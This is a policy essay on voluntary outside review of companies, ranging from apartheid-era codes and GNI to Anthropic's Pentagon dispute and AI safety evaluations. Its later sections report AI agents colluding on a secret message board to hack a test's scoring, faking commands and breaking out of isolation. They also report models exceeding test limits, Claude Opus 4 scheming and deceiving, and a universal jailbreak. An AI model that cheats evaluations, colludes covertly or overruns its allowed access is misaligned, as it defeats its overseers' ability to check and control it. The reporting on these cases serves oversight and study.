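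South Africa could also compel companies to do things the raters would not see. Under the National Key Points Act of 1980, the government could designate a factory or other site as strategic, make its owner secure it, and punish people who disclosed the security arrangements. The government kept the list of sites secret, so Arthur D. Little could not have known which signatories owned sites on it.

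In 1985 Sullivan gave South Africa two years to end apartheid. When it did not, he urged American companies in June 1987 to leave by March 1988. *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that he credited many companies with great progress on equal opportunity but said that "the main pillars of apartheid still remain". He had agonised over what would happen to black workers after the companies left.

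The Los Angeles Times (1987) also reported that after the code's founder abandoned it, a council of 104 chief executives regretted his call and promised that their companies would keep to the original principles for as long as they did business in South Africa. The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* had already reported that black anti-apartheid groups faced a financial crisis as American companies pulled out almost weekly. Signatories had given $200 million to community projects since 1977.

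By then Congress had made a similar code compulsory through the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, passed over President Reagan's veto in October 1986. The Act required American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa to follow a fair employment code, including companies that had never signed the voluntary one. It also barred federal agencies from giving export assistance to companies that ignored the code. Huber (1984), in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, had opposed this kind of compulsion, arguing that the voluntary code had already become "a bureaucratic quagmire". The Act came too late to show how well a compulsory code would work, because General Motors and IBM announced the same month that they were selling their South African businesses, and American employment rules did not bind local buyers.

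Critics thought the code mainly gave companies an answer to campaigners who wanted them out of the country. That is probably true of some signatories. But the code did persuade companies to ignore segregation law inside their own factories, which they could do because the South African government chose not to enforce the law against them.

### Orders that GNI's members could not mention

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about two secret programmes. Through PRISM, the NSA obtained users' communications from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies. Through BULLRUN, it tried to defeat or weaken encryption. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were founding members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), and they had received surveillance orders that American law barred them from describing to its other members.

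The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had spent two years helping to negotiate GNI's principles, resigned in October 2013. It wrote that it could not sign joint statements when it was "not privy to the serious compromises" that the companies might have to make. It also doubted that even independent audits of company practice would uncover weaknesses that governments had created in secret. EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it offered to keep advising GNI from outside. Several other civil society groups stayed because the secrecy of American orders was no reason to stop examining demands from other countries.

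Yahoo had in fact challenged the NSA's demands before a secret court in 2007 and lost. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply, and it gave in during 2008, the year it helped launch GNI. Most of the court papers stayed secret until 2014, so GNI could not credit Yahoo for acting roughly in line with GNI's principles.

Several companies sued for the right to publish how many national security orders they received, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let them give the numbers in broad bands. A reviewer can use these bands to see roughly how many orders a company received, but not whether it read a particular order narrowly or fought it.

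### Google's censored search engine for China

Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, after hackers in China tried to break into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. In August 2018 journalists revealed that it had been working since the previous year on a new search app for China, called Dragonfly. The app would block websites and search terms that the Chinese government disliked, and a prototype reportedly linked searches to users' phone numbers.

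Dragonfly, Google's plan to return to China, should have been an easier case for a review body than PRISM. No government had ordered Google to return, and no secrecy law is known to have stopped it from telling GNI's other members about the plan. Under GNI's principles, companies should assess human rights risks before entering a market. Yet there is no public sign that GNI's civil society members knew about Dragonfly before the press did, and they could not have proposed it as a case study without knowing about it.

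The pressure came instead from Google's employees, about 1,400 of whom signed a letter asking for more openness about the ethics of their work, and some of whom resigned. Human Rights Watch, a GNI member, and other groups also publicly urged Google to drop the project. American politicians attacked it too, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it.

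GNI assessed Google in its 2018/2019 round and did not find that it fell short. The report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessors looked at Dragonfly and decided that Google had weighed the risks properly, or whether the project never came up. Google's membership may still have mattered, since staff and campaigners could accuse it of breaking a public promise, though they could do so only because someone leaked the plan.

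### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American military has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance while those limits were in place. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

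That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction before a new deployment and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have protected people from the surveillance that worried him.

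On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Designation would treat the company as a danger to national security, even though using the Act implied that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here".

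### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the clause it published lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The clause prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it seems a change of policy could weaken the limit.

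OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The company also relies on running its models only in the cloud, behind safeguards it controls, and on having its own security-cleared engineers work with the military. After criticism, it announced on 2 March that the parties had amended the contract to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased data.

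Outsiders can't check most of this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had released only extracts of the contract and that its head of national security denied any obligation to share the wording. The extracts give a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so a reader can't confirm that the other rules are fixed to a particular version. A reviewer with the whole contract could probably settle this quickly.

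### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different statutes against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Three judges, divided 2–1 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. It could not reach or alter a model once the military had it, and the statute is about sabotage | Yes. It trained the model and could in theory influence it, and this statute needs no malice |
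| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because contract negotiations had failed |
| Could it act without hearing Anthropic first? | No | Yes, given the urgency around the war with Iran |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the September ruling matters more for now because, while it stands, some federal contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The law firm also warns that the ruling could let the government punish other suppliers it dislikes.

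The case is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Congress could also step in. In July, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that a defence bill would forbid the Pentagon to designate an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

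### What a review body could have changed

No review body could have stopped Hegseth from signing the designation, but one might have helped earlier, while Anthropic was still negotiating. Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. If every frontier developer had already accepted the same two limits and let outsiders read its military contracts, the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic so easily with a more compliant supplier. Alais (2026) makes the related point that the protections rest on separate deals negotiated by two chief executives, with no common framework or independent verification. But rivals that agree on what they will refuse to sell risk an antitrust case, which an angry administration might well bring.

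Checking whether the military respected the limits would have been much harder than reading the contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, so an assessor at Anthropic would have learned no more than the company knew. OpenAI's arrangement might give a reviewer more to examine, since OpenAI runs the models in the cloud behind its own safeguards, but only if the Pentagon gave the reviewer a security clearance.

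Outside review might also have counted against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the appeals court considered it significant that the company had expressed concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy. Officials who distrust a supplier for voicing doubts could easily also distrust it for letting campaigners and academics judge its military contracts.

Anthropic kept its two limits without such a body and found plenty of support, including from the public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from OpenAI and Google employees, investors, technology trade associations and 149 former judges, among others. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces part of an April order in which the appeals court cited evidence that refusing the Pentagon had benefited Anthropic financially, including Amodei's remark to staff that the company's app was second in the App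 Store. But Anthropic told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

A company that stands up to a government may still not answer outside questions. Amnesty International (2026) wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in May about the human rights risks of military use. OpenAI replied within a week, but Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published. If Anthropic had been a GNI member, it would have had to answer an assessor's questions on such subjects or let the assessor record that it had not.

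### Prompts, outputs and bans

Most government demands on AI companies are less dramatic than Hegseth's, and many concern user data. Abdalla reports that developers may keep prompts, conversation histories and details they have inferred about a user, which can be more personal than anything typed into a search engine. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login details.

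Deleting this data quickly helps defend against such demands, but it conflicts with other promises. A developer that watches for people planning attacks needs records of what they typed, and it also uses conversations to improve its models. Courts can also overrule a deletion policy. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. Reviewers cannot prevent such an order, but they can ask in advance whether the company needs each kind of record and for how long.

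Governments also demand changes to what a model will say. China has required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" since 2023, and the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots there. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, terms broad enough for officials to object to many answers. In its reported work on a chatbot for the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI might negotiate restrictions before the government issues any order.

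A chatbot's refusal to discuss a protest is easier for reviewers to detect than a company's handover of someone's chats to the police, which a secrecy order can hide. Anyone can ask the chatbot the same question about several countries and compare the answers, as Meta's Oversight Board did this year. The comparison does not show whether a government asked for the refusal or the model picked it up in training. Finding out requires access to the company's instructions to the model and its correspondence with officials, and a GNI-style assessor could ask for both.

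A national ban leaves the company with the fewest options. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Just Security doubts that such bans pass the usual human rights test, which requires restrictions on expression to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. But Grok's own output had caused the harm, and both countries restored access within weeks after the company promised better safeguards. Italy similarly blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data. A reviewer who asked only whether xAI had resisted government pressure would have missed the main problem, that the governments had good reason to complain.

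### When outside review is worth having

These cases mostly suggest that review helps where the law leaves a company some choice, and is weakest where a state compels the company to act and forbids it to say so. The American companies in South Africa could improve their own workplaces, and investors could act on the companies' yearly ratings. In the PRISM case, the companies had little choice and could not tell their reviewers about the orders.

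Google's China project is the strongest evidence against the first half of this view. Google was free to decide and apparently free to consult, but it seems to have told GNI's outside members nothing until journalists exposed the plan. Besides being free to choose, a company therefore has to bring its difficult decisions to reviewers before making them, and a company that expects criticism has a reason not to.

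Companies sometimes keep their commitments even when the law conflicts with them. South African law required segregation, but companies desegregated their canteens anyway because the government did not much mind. A legal requirement can therefore be less of an obstacle than its wording suggests, and reviewers who know how officials enforce it can push companies to use that freedom. Yahoo fought the orders it received in secret, with no reviewer watching, which suggests that some companies resist for their own reasons. Anthropic also kept its two limits without a review body, though Hegseth's threats were not a legal order to sell to him.

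Companies can refuse a government's order more easily when another country's law supports them. Telenor could point to European sanctions when the authorities in Myanmar wanted its interception equipment switched on, while Yahoo had no other government to appeal to when its own demanded the data. American developers would be in Yahoo's position if Washington invoked the Defense Production Act, because foreign law would give them little help against an order from their own government.

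The public record is also a biased sample. If an adviser quietly persuaded a company not to store chat logs in a dangerous country, there would be no lawsuit or leak to study. Outsiders would not hear about a company that quietly gave in to a government's demand, and reviewers might not either if the law required secrecy.

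## What AI developers have done with voluntary pledges and outside reviewers

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, though no government had asked it to. That same week, it refused to give up its two limits on military use. Most promises AI developers have made since 2023 are like the one Anthropic withdrew. They concern the company's own conduct, and the pressure to break them comes from competitors, cost and deadlines.

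### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, guard the models' weights against theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for conduct a company had disclosed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

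A score of zero means that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its word. The company may still have protected its model weights, and firms have good reasons to say little about their security. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's design, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public. Much of the wording was also too vague to make clear what a company had to do to comply.

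At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject only partly explains the low scores.

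The gap was widest on governance, where companies could have borrowed practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not commit to having an executive in charge of risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about steps like pausing development. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow all of them to relax their safeguards together.

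Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and they acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Their benchmark is also strict for such a young industry. But vague wording now has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, and it is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

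The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades AI companies on a range of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade in its December 2025 index, a C+.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain danger thresholds until it had safeguards to match. The promise had some effect in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with tighter protection against misuse for biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

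The February 2026 version dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review of some of them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace.

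Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had seen a draft. He liked its emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds for action, the danger could grow in small steps with no single moment that causes alarm. Another reply is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as stopping was becoming expensive.

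Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise is almost exactly the one that advocates of mandatory law give for distrusting pledges, so the episode does not seem to support voluntary schemes. Yet six weeks later, Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. The caution of a company's managers may therefore matter more than its published policy, but outsiders cannot check whether next year's managers will be as cautious.

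### What testers see before a release

Developers have let outsiders test their models since at least 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways outsiders assess the company's work. Some run their own tests on an early version of a model, some review OpenAI's methods, and some are subject experts who try the model on realistic tasks and score its answers. Testers may get versions with fewer safeguards so that they can measure the model's underlying capabilities. Several have also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

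In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt defines the tester's own work and the contract's terms as confidential, so a tester would need permission even to describe those terms. Another lets researchers publish what they learn from versions already released to the public. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says the payment never depends on the results.

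The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that do not rely on developers for income and can draw on their governments' knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons. Developers still choose whether to give them access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, which an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

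The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 went less smoothly. The British institute judged it the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks, and its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards on any forbidden request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration before OpenAI released the model. Although the institute had done its job well, the public still had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

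Some evaluators think testing a finished model is the wrong approach. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, by a researcher at the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such tests, which models often recognise, cannot rule out scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The paper proposes examining the whole training process instead, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

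Testing can also do harm. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the tests' boundaries during cyber evaluations by two outside partners. The testers had lowered the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The most thorough outside review of a developer so far followed an accident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating serious misbehaviour by AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wanted investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI to do a much smaller review of the break-in.

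*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of an outside investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. Of the seven questions they had to answer, six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

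Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its remedies would work. They also did not look into the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review.

The reviewers saw more than outsiders usually do. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had secretly set up. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

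For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the gap in a draft, and OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a much simpler search. To check whether these were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Few reviewers in any industry check whether a company has given them complete records, and the investigators could do so only because the agents had left a separate record.

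About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked in the record, mostly as small experiments. An OpenAI researcher later credited the outside team with revealing the scale of the incident.

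The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, because no human team could have read the transcripts in six days. Their assistant was GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. This meant the model was helping to investigate copies of itself, but the investigators had no obviously better option. Wijk and colleagues write that it made errors they were slow to catch and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

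OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report to the company contained over 100. The investigators could tell readers if a redaction had hidden something important, and they said that none had, apart from those they marked in the text. They admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

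The footnote shows that refusing a company's money does not make a reviewer fully independent, since METR still depends on being invited back. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can demand records, and can publish without an airline's permission. Still, the public learned far more about this incident than about most corporate accidents at a similar stage, and METR has since begun a similar investigation of incidents at Anthropic.

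### The promise to let assessors in

In September, after researchers had left Anthropic and publicly warned about where AI was heading, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same idea and spoke of "employee-like access".

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months with access like a staff member's, which could address some of the main weaknesses of ordinary testing. For example, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so nobody testing products before release would have seen it. Apollo Research argued in late September that testing final versions could not have caught the incident.

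The companies then negotiated with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account of the talks did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

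The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable, because only a few organisations can do outside evaluations, and an evaluator may work inside one laboratory and then, months later, inside its rival. One proposal was to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories simultaneously, and another was to have employees watch them work. But information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best clue to why the model misbehaves. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of how the main model had been trained and used.

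Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, raised a different problem. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which makes money by helping customers adopt the models that Faculty will examine, so a harsh report could cost Accenture sales. Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025 and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

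### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, initially reported that OpenAI had parted with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

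Two of the three say OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

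OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It has not said publicly what the three researchers did.

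Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Employers often have legal reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, and a company that shares secrets with outside evaluators needs rules about who may share what. The three researchers also had reason to present themselves well. But the effect on outside review depends only partly on who is right. Investigators learn a great deal from employees who mention things nobody thought to ask about, and Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California's new whistleblower law offers little help because it mainly protects people who report dangers to officials or to responsible people inside the company, and METR is neither.

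The three sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter asking it to keep its promise to embed auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to keep its researchers talking to outside ones. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

### What OpenAI's assessors received

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are working on different questions under different terms.

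| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine the controls on them or on their successors | Six staff for four months; speaks to employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
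| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that look inside the model | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get relevant code, data and training records that include the models' reasoning, and will be able to question intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, so readers might see a worrying conclusion without enough evidence to judge it.

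Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the evaluator has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is an improvement on the contract language OpenAI published a year earlier, which kept the terms themselves secret.

Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the dismissals, few employees are likely to try. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise"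 that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. The programme probably does meet them, since the accord has so few requirements for what an evaluator must see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily with credible partners but argues that it still falls short of what Altman promised.

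That verdict seems fair, though "nobody was forcing it" needs some qualification. OpenAI had faced months of bad publicity over its agents, and California sued it on the day of the announcement. It is unclear how far the programme would have gone without that pressure.

### Who pays, and who depends on whom

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small evaluation groups, mostly nonprofits, that developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars now want to rely on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", because nobody has found a viable way to pay for the work. The UK government's institute is the main exception, with a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025.

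The groups have chosen different compromises. METR refuses payment for assessments but accepts free use of the models. Apollo sells a monitoring product, and in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, which can take investors and make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. It has also published joint research with OpenAI, so it knows the company's systems well and has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

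None of these arrangements includes the random assignment, central funding or repeat measurements that the Gujarat trial used to make auditors more honest. Developers could pay into a central fund without waiting for a law, but they would still control access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR takes no fees, but its footnote about its own judgement calls is evidence for her point.

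### Whether a review has ever stopped a release

There is no public record of a voluntary outside review stopping the release of a frontier model, or delaying one by a known length of time. The government directive that took Anthropic's models off the market in June was compulsory, and Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview.

Reviews have led to smaller changes. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed it in response. The company recorded which suggestions it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The British institute's jailbreak led to changes in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and the American centre's discovery led to repairs in ChatGPT Agent.

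A reviewer came closest to blocking a release in May 2025. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version after changing the training, which it said had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour, so it is hard to know how much difference Apollo made.

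Outside review may have caused other delays that nobody has announced, and contracts might stop testers from mentioning them. But the reported terms of the new assessments at OpenAI concern access and publication, and none would let an assessor hold back a release. The assessors' main power is to publish, and their first report may take a while because Transluce's six-week pilot, announced on 13 November, will run until at least Christmas.

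## Whether voluntary review delays regulation or prepares for it

OpenAI's outside assessors will probably begin to report while the new Congress is deciding whether to require such assessments by law. Critics of voluntary schemes expect reports like these to weaken the case for a law, because a company with an auditor and a signed pledge can tell legislators that the problem is being handled, and legislators with a crowded timetable may readily accept this. The critics also expect any later law to start from terms the companies chose.

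Supporters think the schemes make a good law possible. Legislators cannot usefully require an audit that nobody knows how to carry out, so somebody first has to test the methods, train the staff and find out which standards fail. A scheme might both postpone a law by several years and improve it.

### Experiments on the demand for regulation

The most direct evidence for delay comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, the bird conservation society, helped the researchers reach the activists. The work covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking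 much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

The results for activists and officials are the most worrying. Voters seldom follow these subjects closely and might take a company's promise at face value, but activists are professionally skeptical of such promises, and officials write the rules.

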